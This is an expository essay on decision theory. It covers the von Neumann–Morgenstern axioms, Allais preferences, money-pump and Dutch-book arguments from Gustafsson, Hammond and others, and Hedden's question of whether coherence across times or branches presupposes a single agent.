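# Whether coherent preferences across branches or copies presuppose a single decision-making agent

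## Preferences, plans and decision points

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs, preferences and choices should relate to one another. In the orthodox version, expected utility theory, the agent gives every possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. For each option, the agent weights these numbers by the outcomes' probabilities and adds them up, then takes the option with the highest total. Much of the case for the theory rests on comparing choices that the agent makes at different times, or would have made if events had gone differently. Do such comparisons presuppose that a single agent makes all the choices?

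Anna tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, a friend offers her either $100 in cash or a ticket with an even chance of paying $250 and otherwise nothing. If it lands tails, he makes her the same offer. Suppose Anna would take the cash after heads and the ticket after tails. She will make only one of these choices, and each looks reasonable alone, but the pair is odd because nothing in the offer depends on the coin. Now suppose the offer after tails goes to her brother Ben instead. If Anna would take the cash and Ben would take the ticket, the pair is no longer odd, because people differ in their taste for risk. But if they both live off one account and pay their winnings into it, the pair is somewhat odd again, even though two people still make the choices.

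### Lotteries, utilities and the four axioms

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. Anna's ticket is a lottery with two outcomes, and the cash is a lottery with one. A preference ranking orders lotteries from worst to best, with ties allowed. A utility function *u* gives each outcome a number, and the expected utility of a lottery is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome:

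EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

The numbers come from the agent's attitude to risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday. If she likes Bangkok exactly as much as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok gets 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. A scale from 1 to 5, with Bangkok at 4, would do equally well, because the zero and the unit are arbitrary. They are also arbitrary for each person separately. Two travellers can agree on the whole ranking while one loves the idea of Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least, so these numbers alone give no way to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

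All this takes for granted that she values a gamble at its expected utility. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which rankings allow that description. In their usual modern form the conditions are four:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
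- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: the agent prefers A to B exactly when she prefers a mixture of A with C to the same mixture of B with C, whatever C is and whatever the (non-zero) chance of getting A or B.

Continuity rules out any outcome so bad that the agent would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people who think they would refuse any risk of death for $10 would still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

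Independence requires that a preference between two options not depend on what they share. The rationale is that the possible results of a lottery are mutually exclusive. A left shoe is worth more to someone who also has the right one, but nobody receives both the heads prize and the tails prize from one coin toss. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had this idea but didn't state the axiom. Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, trace the omission to a technical choice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern mixed classes of equally good lotteries, which implicitly assumes independence, whereas later writers mix the lotteries themselves. Jacob Marschak and John Nash first published the condition, in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*. Fishburn and Wakker also quote Samuelson (1952), who wrote in *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom* that he came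 to accept it after "much brooding over the magic words 'mutually-exclusive'".

Many people's preferences violate the axiom. In a pair of choices due to the economist Maurice Allais, they prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 66% chance of $2,400, a 33% chance of $2,500 and a 1% chance of nothing. When the experimenter replaces the shared 66% chance of $2,400 with a 66% chance of nothing in both options, the same people switch to the option with the $2,500 prize.

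Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking of lotteries over finitely many outcomes satisfies their four axioms if and only if some utility function exists for which the higher-ranked lottery always has the higher expected utility. That function is unique apart from its zero and its unit. Their theorem assumes that the ranking covers every mixture of the lotteries in it, and that a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries counts as the simple lottery with the same final odds. The mathematics is secure. In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) wrote out the existence and uniqueness proofs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step. The dispute is over whether a rational ranking has to satisfy the axioms. The theorem does not involve time, and the ranking could belong to a household or a committee as well as to a person.

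### Why utility is linear in probability

In *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem*, Peterson starts from the fact that a finite set of mutually comparable prizes has a best member O and a worst member W. The gamble [x] yields O with probability x and W otherwise. The utility u(P) of any lottery P is the value of x at which the agent is indifferent between P and [x], and continuity ensures that such a value exists.

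The proof needs independence in the form that Fishburn and Wakker call a substitution principle: if the agent is indifferent between two lotteries, she stays indifferent when one replaces the other inside a larger mixture. Mix P and Q with probabilities λ and 1 − λ, and write ~ for indifference. Then

λP + (1 − λ)Q ~ λ[u(P)] + (1 − λ)[u(Q)]

λ[u(P)] + (1 − λ)[u(Q)] = [λu(P) + (1 − λ)u(Q)]

The first line applies independence twice, once to replace P and once to replace Q. The second line only adds up the chances of getting O. So the utility of the mixture is λu(P) + (1 − λ)u(Q), the weighted average of its parts' utilities. Without the first line, the value of a mixture could depend on how its parts combine.

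### Trees and policies

A decision tree shows the stages of Anna's situation. The tree branches at chance points, where events determine what happens next, and at decision points. A decision point is one occasion of choice, with the information and options available there. Her tree begins with the coin toss, and each outcome leads to a decision point with two options.

A policy is a plan that specifies an act for every decision point the agent might face, including those she will never reach. Anna has four policies. Each produces a lottery, so ranking the lotteries also ranks the policies. We assign $250 a utility of 1 and $0 a utility of 0, and assume that Anna finds $100 exactly as good as a 60% chance of $250.

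| After heads | After tails | Chance of $0 | Chance of $100 | Chance of $250 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cash | cash | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| cash | ticket | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.55 |
| ticket | cash | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.55 |
| ticket | ticket | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 |

The expected utilities of the two mixed policies are halfway between those of the uniform ones, whatever utilities Anna assigns to the cash and the ticket. If she prefers one to the other, independence requires her to rank the policy of always choosing it above any mixture of the two. A mixed policy can be among her best only if she is indifferent. If Anna strictly prefers a mixed policy to both uniform ones, she therefore violates independence, which gives a precise meaning to the complaint that her two choices don't fit together.

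On the standard account, Anna learns from the coin toss by Bayesian updating, also called conditionalisation. After learning E, an agent's new probability for any hypothesis H is her old probability for H given E, which is P(H and E) divided by P(E). Suppose Anna thought the coin was equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and she sees it land heads. A two-headed coin was certain to land heads and a fair one had a probability of 1/2, so her earlier probability for heads was 3/4. Her probability that the coin is two-headed therefore rises from 1/2 to (1/2) ÷ (3/4) = 2/3. Her probability for tails falls to zero, so what she would have done or won after tails no longer affects her expectations. Updateless theories instead evaluate whole policies using the original probabilities, so they still count what would have happened after tails.

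### From a ranking to an act

The table ranks policies as they stand before the toss. To choose after the toss, Anna needs a rule for decision points. She could carry out the policy that ranked highest at the start, which is dynamic consistency. Or she could base her choice only on what she can still reach, which is separability (the economist Peter Hammond calls it consequentialism). Given the preferences in the table, Anna takes the cash under either rule.

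Suppose instead that Anna likes the mixed lottery best, the certain $100 next and the ticket least. Before the toss, she plans to take the cash after heads and the ticket after tails. The coin lands tails, so under her plan she should take the ticket. But her only remaining options are the cash and the ticket, and she prefers the cash. Her ranking of lotteries has not changed, and it does not by itself determine what she will do.

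Preferences can also change as an agent moves through the tree. Homer's Ulysses would most like to sail past the Sirens unbound, hear them and get home, but he knows that once he hears them he will want to stay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses his case to compare ways of choosing in a tree. A naive Ulysses treats every path as open to him, sails unbound and never gets home. A sophisticated Ulysses predicts his later choice, reasons backwards from it and has the crew tie him to the mast. A resolute chooser sticks at each later point to the plan that was best at the outset. Defenders of resolute choice mostly have in mind someone like the second Anna, who violates independence but whose tastes don't change, unlike those of Ulysses under the Sirens' spell.

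Any rule that uses expected utilities also needs probabilities for what will follow each act, and decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use. In evidential decision theory, an act's value depends on what the act is evidence for, while in causal decision theory it depends on what the act causes.

The two differ in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick (1969) made famous in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. You face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and you may take either the opaque box alone or both. A being that has never, so far as you know, predicted your choices wrongly has already predicted this one. If it predicted that you would take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 inside; if it predicted that you would take both, it left the opaque box empty.

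If the being is 99% accurate and dollars stand in for utility, taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there. On the evidential calculation, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The causal calculation starts from the fact that nothing you do now can alter the contents. Whatever the chance that the million is there, taking both boxes adds $1,000, so on this calculation you should take both. With these sums, the evidential calculation favours one box at any accuracy above 50.05%.

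In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box tend to end up richer than those who take both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains how a causal theorist can accept this. It may well be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the being makes its prediction, even though taking both remains the rational act once the boxes are on the table. The best policy and the best act at a given point therefore differ here, even for someone whose ranking satisfies all four axioms.

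### Three senses of "one agent"

The claim that one agent makes both choices in the coin case may mean that one set of preferences governs both choices. In this sense, Ulysses is two agents, since he has one ranking before the song and another during it. Anna and Ben are one agent if they weigh risks alike and care only about the balance of their account.

The claim may instead be that one decision fixes every act. If Anna leaves a solicitor written instructions before the toss, covering both heads and tails, she settles both branches with one decision. If she waits for the result, she decides in whichever branch comes about, and the other choice is only one she would have made. The psychological twins in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of causal decision theory are harder to classify. They play a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by not cooperating, whatever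 the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. They have no contact, and each knows that the other thinks exactly as he does. A causal theorist counts two decisions, each settling one act, and advises each twin not to cooperate. An evidential theorist treats one twin's cooperation as excellent evidence of the other's, which can be reason enough to cooperate. Neither theorist thereby treats the twins as one agent in every sense, because each twin collects his own payoff.

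A third meaning of "single agent" is a single bearer of gains and losses. The usual objection to incoherent choices is that they leave the agent worse off by its own lights. In a money pump, for instance, a series of offers leads the agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. This objection requires someone who ends up worse off, but identifying them does not settle whose preferences were at fault. Suppose Anna prefers red cars, Ben prefers blue ones, and they own a blue car together. A dealer swaps it for a red one at Anna's request, for $50 from their joint account, and the next day swaps it back at Ben's request for another $50. They end up with their original car and $100 less, even though Anna's ranking and Ben's can each satisfy all four axioms.

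## How money pumps are used to argue for expected utility

The car dealer made his $100 because one swap followed Anna's ranking and the other followed Ben's. Showing that a set of preferences is irrational requires a similar loss from a single ranking that stays the same throughout. The oldest example, which Gustafsson (2022) retells in *Money-Pump Arguments* from a 1955 paper, concerns transitivity. A dean has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. She would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, for the much better pay. But she prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, and the full professorship to the associate one, because each time the title is better and the pay only a little worse. The dean charges her $20 for each switch to a position she prefers. After three switches she is back to the original offer and has paid $60.

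A candidate who foresees all three offers can avoid the money pump. She knows that if she accepted the associate professorship, she would then pay for the last swap and end up a full professor with nothing gained for her money. She prefers the assistant professorship to that outcome, so she keeps it.

Gustafsson therefore has the exploiter ask for money at the start. The candidate can pay $20 to keep the full professorship and end the negotiations. If she refuses, the dean offers to swap it for the associate professorship, and if she refuses that, for the assistant professorship. She would accept the last offer if she reached it. Knowing this, she would accept the associate professorship, since she prefers it to the assistant professorship. So refusing to pay would make her an associate professor, and she would rather pay $20 and stay a full professor. Yet she could have kept that post for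 free by turning down every offer.

### The Allais choices

A pump for independence needs chance as well as offers, and the natural victim is someone with the preferences that Allais described. In the version with large prizes, one of a hundred tickets will win:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
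| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Allais choosers prefer A to B because A makes them millionaires for certain. They prefer D to C because they will probably get nothing either way and D's prize is five times as large. Allais's own prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs. In *The Allais paradox*, Mongin (2019) stresses that Allais meant the case as an argument about "the rational man" and not "the real man".

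Once someone knows that the winning ticket is among the first eleven, A and C each give her $1 million, while B and D each give her a gamble G, which has a 10/11 chance of paying $5 million and otherwise pays nothing. On tickets 12–100, A and B both pay $1 million, and C and D both pay nothing. By independence, anyone who prefers A to B must prefer $1 million to G, and so must prefer C to D.

The same conflict appears when the outcomes are assigned utilities. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, winning $1 million has a utility of *x*, and winning $5 million has a utility of 1, then preferring A to B requires *x* > 0.89*x* + 0.10, which means 0.11*x* > 0.10. Preferring D to C requires 0.10 > 0.11*x*, so no value of *x* satisfies both.

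### A pump on the 11% branch

Suppose Maya has the Allais preferences and holds C. An official will first announce whether the winning ticket is among the first eleven, and later announce which ticket it is. Before the first announcement, a dealer offers her D for C and $1. She prefers D by more than a dollar's worth, so she pays. If the winning ticket is not among the first eleven, she wins nothing and has lost the dollar. If it is, she now holds G, and the dealer offers her a sure million for G and another $1. If she prefers the sure million, she pays again.

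| | Tickets 12–100 | Tickets 1–11 |
|---|---|---|
| Maya keeps C | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Maya makes both swaps | −$1 | $999,998 |

She ends up worse off whichever ticket wins.

The pump depends on her preferring the sure million to G, and Gustafsson points out that Allais preferences alone don't commit anyone to a preference between the two. But the dealer can also profit if she prefers G. He starts her with B, charges her $1 to swap it for A, and on the 11% branch charges another $1 to swap the million for G. She then does worse on every ticket than if she had kept B. If she is indifferent, taking a few dollars off the million makes her prefer G.

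This pump also fails if Maya knows about both offers, because she sees that buying D would only bring her back to C with less money, and she refuses. Gustafsson's Independence Money Pump avoids this problem by starting her with D and again putting the payment first. For $1, the dealer will let her keep D and make no further offer. If she refuses and the ticket is among the first eleven, he will offer her a sure million for G at no charge. She knows that she would accept, so refusing now amounts to having C. She prefers D less a dollar to C, so she pays. Had she refused both offers, she would have kept D for free, so on every ticket she is exactly $1 worse off than she needed to be.

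Maya pays here to avoid choosing later, when she would have more information. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that every violation of independence leads to some situation like this. By contrast, I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected utility maximiser who updates by conditionalisation will always seek free evidence that may bear on her decision, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

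Another of Gustafsson's pumps works whatever Maya thinks of G. With the Allais lotteries, a fair coin will give her C if it lands heads and B if it lands tails. Before the toss, the dealer offers to leave her alone for $1. If she refuses, he will offer to swap her C for D after heads, or her B for A after tails, for $2 in either case. She would accept either swap. But an even chance of C or B and an even chance of D or A both give her a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. Refusing would therefore leave her with the odds she started with and $2 less, so she pays $1 to keep the same odds.

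This pump also assumes that Maya prefers a lottery to one with the same odds and less money in every outcome. Defenders of Allais preferences can hardly object to this assumption. The philosopher Lara Buchak, who developed a theory in 2013 on which those preferences are rational, accepts a stronger dominance principle.

### Hammond's theorem

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, derived independence without a dealer. In its usual form, his result is that an agent who satisfies dynamic consistency and separability in every finite decision tree has preferences satisfying independence. A small tree illustrates the idea of the proof. With probability *p*, Maya reaches a decision point where she can choose X or Y, and otherwise she gets Z. Suppose she would choose X if she faced X and Y alone.

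1. At the decision point Z is out of reach, so by separability she chooses as she would if X and Y were all there was. She takes X.
2. By dynamic consistency, taking X was also her best plan at the start. So she ranked it above the plan of taking Y.
3. The plan of taking X gives X with probability *p* and Z otherwise, and the plan of taking Y gives Y with probability *p* and Z otherwise. So she prefers the mixture containing X.

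The steps are the same whatever Z is. If X is $1 million, Y is G and *p* is 11%, then setting Z to $1 million gives the choice between A and B, and setting it to $0 gives the choice between C and D. So Maya has to choose the same way in both.

The third step assumes that Maya values a plan only for the lottery it yields, so she doesn't care whether chance operates before or after her choice, or in how many stages. Hammond built this into his premise of consequentialism, which requires behaviour to depend on the available consequences and not on the shape of the tree. Consequentialism is therefore stronger than separability alone. If the agent must also behave consistently in every part of a tree that she might reach, consequentialism also yields a complete and transitive ranking, so Hammond doesn't have to assume one. Adding continuity gives expected utility.

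The proof also needs the small tree to exist for every X, Y and Z, so Hammond's *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022) assumes an unrestricted domain of finite trees, including every subtree the agent might still face. The proof also requires *p* to be above zero. If Maya had no chance of reaching the decision point, both plans would yield Z for certain, so either act there would belong to a best plan. By separability, either act would then be acceptable in a direct choice too, and she would have to be indifferent between everything. Hammond conceded that his 1988 argument didn't treat zero-probability events satisfactorily. His *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* extends the argument with a richer kind of probability.

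The theorem shows that the two premises together imply independence, but it doesn't show that everyone who violates independence will lose money. The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* makes this its main objection, arguing that the dealer can't exploit a resolute chooser, who gives up separability. Maya paid to be left alone because she kept separability and chose in the sophisticated way.

### Gustafsson's premises

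Gustafsson spells out what his pump for independence assumes:

- Decision-tree separability: what is rational at a decision point depends only on what the agent can still reach.
- Backward induction: she reasons back from her later choices, as the sophisticated Ulysses does, at least wherever she can arrive without first choosing irrationally.
- Unexploitability: if she knows what decision problem she faces, she does not pay for something that she could have kept for free by walking away from every offer.
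- Small losses: if she prefers X to Y, some loss is small enough that she would still prefer X with that loss to Y.
- Possibility: the decision tree in the pump could arise with the outcomes he puts in it.
- No rational luck: if some possible situation would force her preferences into a violation of a requirement of rationality, those preferences are irrational everywhere.

The last premise is why the argument applies even if Maya never meets such a dealer. The dealer only reveals a fault that, according to Gustafsson, her preferences already have.

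The limit on backward induction addresses an old worry that an agent predicting her later choices may have to assume she will still be rational after an earlier choice that no rational agent would have made. Gustafsson agrees that this assumption is too strong. In his pumps, the rational response to the first offer ends the game, so he can argue by contradiction instead. If refusing were rational, Maya would still be rational at the next decision point and would then take the million, which would make refusing a mistake.

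Separability is the most criticized assumption. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, another forum post, argues that separability treats the chooser as someone who cannot remember how she got where she is. The post *On Money-Pump Arguments* cites a counterexample by the AI researcher Scott Garrabrant, in which an updateless agent violates independence but avoids the pump.

Even with all six premises, the pump works only against reversals, where someone prefers X to Y but prefers the mixture containing Y to the one containing X. Gustafsson, in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, shows that ruling out reversals is not enough to yield expected utility, even with the other three axioms, because someone could still prefer X to Y but be indifferent between the mixtures. He extends the argument to this person by making X slightly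 worse, so that she still prefers it to Y. The mixture containing the worsened X is worse than the original mixture. Since she is indifferent between the original and the mixture containing Y, she prefers the mixture containing Y to the worsened one, which is a reversal. This step requires transitivity and the principle that making one prize worse makes the whole lottery worse. Completeness is needed to rule out anyone who cannot compare the mixtures at all.

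There are also exploitation arguments for completeness and continuity. Suppose someone cannot compare an apple with an orange, and still could not if the apple were slightly worse. She may swap the apple for the orange, and then the orange for the slightly worse apple, without choosing against a preference. For continuity, suppose someone would accept no risk of sudden death, however small, for a second candy bar. She would pay some fixed sum to remove the risk, however improbable it became. Someone who trades with her is certain to receive that sum and takes on only a tiny chance of a loss, which can be made as small as we like. Because that chance never reaches zero, Gustafsson claims only that this is almost a money-pump argument.

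### Disappointment and the description of outcomes

A defender of Maya could reply that the table leaves out disappointment, which she cares about. If ticket 1 wins, she gets nothing under either B or D, but she will feel terrible under B because she gave up a sure million, whereas under D she was likely to get nothing anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that treating the disappointing zero as a separate outcome removes the conflict with independence, because B and D no longer give her the same thing on ticket 1.

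Even a moderate amount of disappointment is enough to produce the Allais preferences. On the earlier scale, from 0 for nothing to 1 for $5 million, suppose $1 million is worth 0.9 and a disappointing nothing is worth −0.2. Then A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 0.89 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 1 − 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.899, while C is worth 0.099 and D is worth 0.10. Maya therefore maximises expected utility by preferring A to B and D to C, which are the Allais preferences.

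The redescription also changes what happened in the Independence Money Pump. Suppose Maya refuses to pay the dealer and plans to turn down the million if he offers it. She could then end up with nothing on ticket 1 after passing up a sure million, so keeping D this way is worth only 0.098, whereas D is worth 0.10 if the dealer leaves her alone. Paying the dollar gets her the more valuable D, which she could not have had for free. Gustafsson's premises require a tree that is not possible, because she cannot turn down a sure million and then get nothing without being disappointed. Hammond's unrestricted domain fails for the same reason.

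Anybody can use this defence, including the candidate with the circular job preferences. She can say that a full professorship she has paid for is a different outcome from one she has paid for when she could have kept it for free. If any difference in description may count as a difference in outcome, then every pattern of choice satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. Some philosophers accept this and treat the theory as a way of organising what we know about an agent's beliefs and desires. But anyone who wants to use it to criticise Maya has to limit which differences in description count.

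Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them, a restriction close to one that the philosopher John Broome had suggested. He applies it to an example that the economist Mark Machina had used against separability. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright. Before the toss she is indifferent between the children, but after Abigail wins, she prefers that Abigail have it. Gustafsson answers that Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly, and a mother may reasonably care about fairness. But he thinks it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having been money-pumped, because by the time the agent could act on that concern, the chance to keep what she had for free is a sunk cost.

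Disappointment seems closer to fairness than to a sunk cost, if Maya would really feel it. A miserable evening is part of the outcome, and nobody has to be indifferent to it. So the pump doesn't work against an Allais chooser who accurately foresees such an evening. But Maya could feel no disappointment and still prefer A to B and D to C because of how the risks combine. Buchak's theory allows these preferences. On her theory, winning nothing has the same value in every lottery, but how much it counts towards the value of the whole lottery varies. Redescribing the outcomes wouldn't help Maya then, and she would have to reject one of Gustafsson's other premises.

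The pump was meant to show that Maya's preferences fail by her own standards, but with a restriction of this kind it relies on a judgement about which differences she may care about. Gustafsson acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal decision theory. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz similarly favours keeping the expected-utility rule simple and placing the constraints on the utility function. He reports that Mongin and Jean Baccelli think it would be "utterly unpractical" to model regret in this way, and he accepts that they may be right.

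### What the pump assumes about the chooser

In every money pump, the exploited agent keeps the same preferences from the first offer to the last. Gustafsson uses this to answer Brian Hedden's comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma. The two players in that game do worse than they could have done together because they want different things. The earlier and later Maya want the same things, and the later one knows what the earlier one did, so they don't have that excuse. Maya could escape the dealer by changing her preferences, but Gustafsson would count that as a success for the argument, since it was directed at the preferences she gave up.

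Maya must also know the whole decision tree, including the offers that depend on chance. Losing money to someone better informed isn't a sign of irrationality, so the dealer may not rely on anything that Maya doesn't know.

Finally, all the payments have to come out of one account, which can hold money or any other good the agent cares about. Suppose in the first pump the Maya who bought D and the Maya who later bought the sure million had separate accounts. Each would have paid a dollar for something she preferred to what she had. The $2 loss on the 11% branch appears only when someone adds the two accounts together.

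In the Independence Money Pump, Maya pays only once, at the start, but the complaint against her still concerns two choices. She could have kept D for free only by refusing the dealer both then and later, on the 11% branch. Buchak and others have objected that the earlier Maya cannot bring about the later refusal, so she never had the option of keeping D for free. Gustafsson replies that he is criticising her preferences, not her first choice, which was rational given those preferences. He objects to the preferences because they prevent her from relying on herself to refuse later. That reply assumes that the person who would accept the million on the 11% branch is the same agent as the one who paid the dollar.

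## Whether the earlier and the later chooser are one agent

Two people can together guarantee themselves a loss without either being irrational. In 1991 the philosopher David Christensen gave the case of a married couple who disagree about the weather. One partner thinks rain is 60% likely tomorrow and pays $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 if it rains. The other thinks a dry day is 60% likely and pays the same for a bet that returns $1 if it stays dry. Together they spend $1.20 and get $1 back, so they lose $0.20 whatever the weather.

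Suppose that one woman buys the first bet on Monday, changes her mind overnight and buys the second on Tuesday. She loses the same $0.20. Christensen asked why her beliefs on the two days should fit together when the beliefs of two spouses need not. A shared purse can't explain the difference, because the couple have one too. So it must matter that she is one person, and Gustafsson's case against Maya seems to need the same assumption. One could resist the money pump by denying that being one person matters, or by linking Maya's two choices so closely that the dealer has nothing to sell her.

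### Bets on a foreseeable change of mind

Philosophers call a set of bets that together guarantee a loss a Dutch book. David Lewis used one to argue that a rational person updates by conditionalisation, and Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, works through an example that we can put in terms of the weather. Clara thinks there is a 50% chance that her barometer will fall tonight. She now gives rain a probability of 75% on the supposition that it falls. But when she actually sees it fall, she will give rain only 65%. A bookmaker who knows this offers her two bets straight away and a third if the barometer falls:

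| | Barometer falls, rain | Barometer falls, no rain | Barometer doesn't fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$25 | −$75 | $0 |
| Bet 2 | +$5 | +$5 | −$5 |
| Bet 3 | −$35 | +$65 | no offer |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

Each bet is fair by the probabilities Clara has when she accepts it. For the third bet, 0.65 × $35 and 0.35 × $65 both equal $22.75. The bookmaker adds a cent to each deal so that she prefers to accept, and she still ends up almost $5 poorer in every case.

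The bookmaker's profit is certain only because he knows beforehand how Clara will respond to the barometer. No bookmaker could have set out on Monday to exploit the other woman's change of mind if nobody could foresee it. Skyrms (1993), in *Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments*, replies to Christensen that coherence here is a property of a whole strategy for changing one's beliefs, not just of a pair of beliefs on two days. Lewis had proved that a strategy is coherent only if the person's present degrees of belief obey the probability axioms and she updates by conditionalisation. Skyrms adds that every such strategy is coherent.

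On this account, something is wrong with Clara before the barometer moves, because the probabilities she holds don't fit the rule she holds at the same time for changing them. The argument no longer depends much on how the earlier and later Clara are related, as long as the later bet follows from a rule the earlier Clara already has.

But people also foresee changes of mind that they don't endorse. Christensen pointed out that anyone who knows what she had for breakfast, and knows that she will have forgotten in a year, can lose to a bookmaker in the same way. She violates Bas van Fraassen's principle of Reflection, which requires that if you suppose you will later give a hypothesis a probability of *n*, you give it *n* now on that supposition. Suppose Clara expects nerves to make her underrate herself tonight. On the supposition that she will then give herself a 65% chance of passing an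 exam, she now gives herself 75%. If we replace the falling barometer in the table with "tonight Clara says 65%" and rain with "Clara passes", she loses $5 again, even though she may be right about her nerves.

R. A. Briggs argued in 2009 that the barometer bets expose incoherence, while the exam bets expose Clara's doubt about her own later judgement. Briggs's test is, roughly, to take the bets her beliefs recommend and ask what they would pay in situations where she didn't have those beliefs. Clara accepts three bets if she says 65% tonight. In a situation where she says something else, the first would pay nothing, the second would cost her $5, and the third would bring in $65 if she fails the exam, so she could gain $60. She is sure to lose on the bets only because she is going to have the 65% belief. In the barometer case, she follows a rule of taking the third bet only if the barometer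 falls, and she loses $5 whether it falls or not.

Philosophers still disagree about the test. Hedden cites a 2012 paper by Anna Mahtani as a rebuttal. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* proposes a different test. An agent is incoherent if and only if she would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. The Dutch book argument for Reflection fails on this test too, but the paper leaves open whether the argument for conditionalisation does.

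Briggs's distinction hardly helps Maya, because she doesn't doubt her later judgement when she pays a dollar to avoid choosing on the 11% branch. She expects the later Maya to know more and to apply the same ranking without mistakes.

### Rationality at a single time

Hedden rejects the argument for conditionalisation as well as the one for Reflection. On his view, what you ought to believe at one time doesn't directly depend on what you believe at other times. Your beliefs about your own past and future opinions also play the same role as your beliefs about other people's opinions, so the earlier and the later Clara are related as the two spouses are. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* defines a requirement as irreducibly diachronic if someone can fail to satisfy it without violating any requirement that applies at a single time. Hedden thinks there are no such requirements.

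One of his arguments uses cases where personal identity is unclear. A machine scans a woman in New York, vaporises her body and builds an exact duplicate in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as one of them, both or neither. But we can work out what the woman in Los Angeles ought to believe about quantum mechanics from her evidence alone, without settling this. Under conditionalisation, however, the original woman's beliefs constrain hers only if they are the same person.

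His other argument is that what you ought to believe depends only on your present state of mind. He illustrates it with a case from Frank Arntzenius. The guardians of Shangri La toss a fair coin to decide whether a traveller will come by the mountains or by the sea. If she comes by the sea, then when she arrives they replace her memory of the journey with a memory of the mountains. A traveller who comes by the mountains is certain of her route along the way. Once she arrives, she would have the same memories whichever way she had come, so she should be only 50% confident that she came by the mountains. But she has learnt nothing new that bears on her route, so conditionalisation requires her to stay certain.

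Hedden proposes instead that there is one rational set of starting probabilities, and that at each moment a person should conditionalise it on all the evidence she has. If she does this and never loses evidence, her beliefs will change exactly as conditionalisation requires. This still lets Hedden criticise a physicist who changes his interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day. The physicist's evidence hasn't changed, so at most one of his opinions can be the right response to it.

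Many epistemologists deny that evidence always supports a single opinion. It is even harder to believe that evidence always supports a single set of preferences, since it doesn't settle how much risk a person should take. If several attitudes to risk are rational, someone could adopt a different one every hour, and pay a dealer each time, without being irrational at any moment. Hedden mentions a fallback for beliefs, which is that it may be irrational to plan, or to be disposed, to abandon one's present probabilities. A similar rule for preferences would also apply at a single time.

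In *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, Hedden (2013) applies his view to action, using Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman. The nobleman is a fervent leftist who will inherit $100,000 at sixty, and he knows that by then he will be a fervent rightist. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of the money to left-wing causes, and at sixty he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. At each age he prefers to make the donation he favors at that age, whatever he does at the other. But at both ages he would rather give nothing than make both donations, which would cancel each other out.

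Critics usually say that the nobleman ought not to make both donations. Hedden replies that "ought" doesn't apply to pairs of acts performed years apart. If a person ought to do something, she must be able to do it and believe that she can. Whether it is an option for her must also depend only on her present beliefs and desires. He argues that only the decisions she can make now meet all these conditions. If the young nobleman believes that he can bind his older self, he ought to decide to give early and not to give late. If he believes that he can't, he does best to give early, and at sixty he does best to give late, so he never makes a decision that he ought not to have made.

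By the same reasoning, if Maya knows that she would accept the million on the 11% branch, she can't now make it the case that she refuses both offers. Her best decision is to pay the dollar. Gustafsson agrees about that decision but still blames her preferences. Hedden thinks blaming the preferences needs a further argument, and he points out that philosophers don't always do so in similar cases. In one example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them one at a time. Anyone who eats infinitely many goes to hell, but no single slice makes the difference, so it always seems better to eat the next one. Someone who reasons this way about every slice ends up in hell, yet few philosophers conclude that it was irrational to want each slice.

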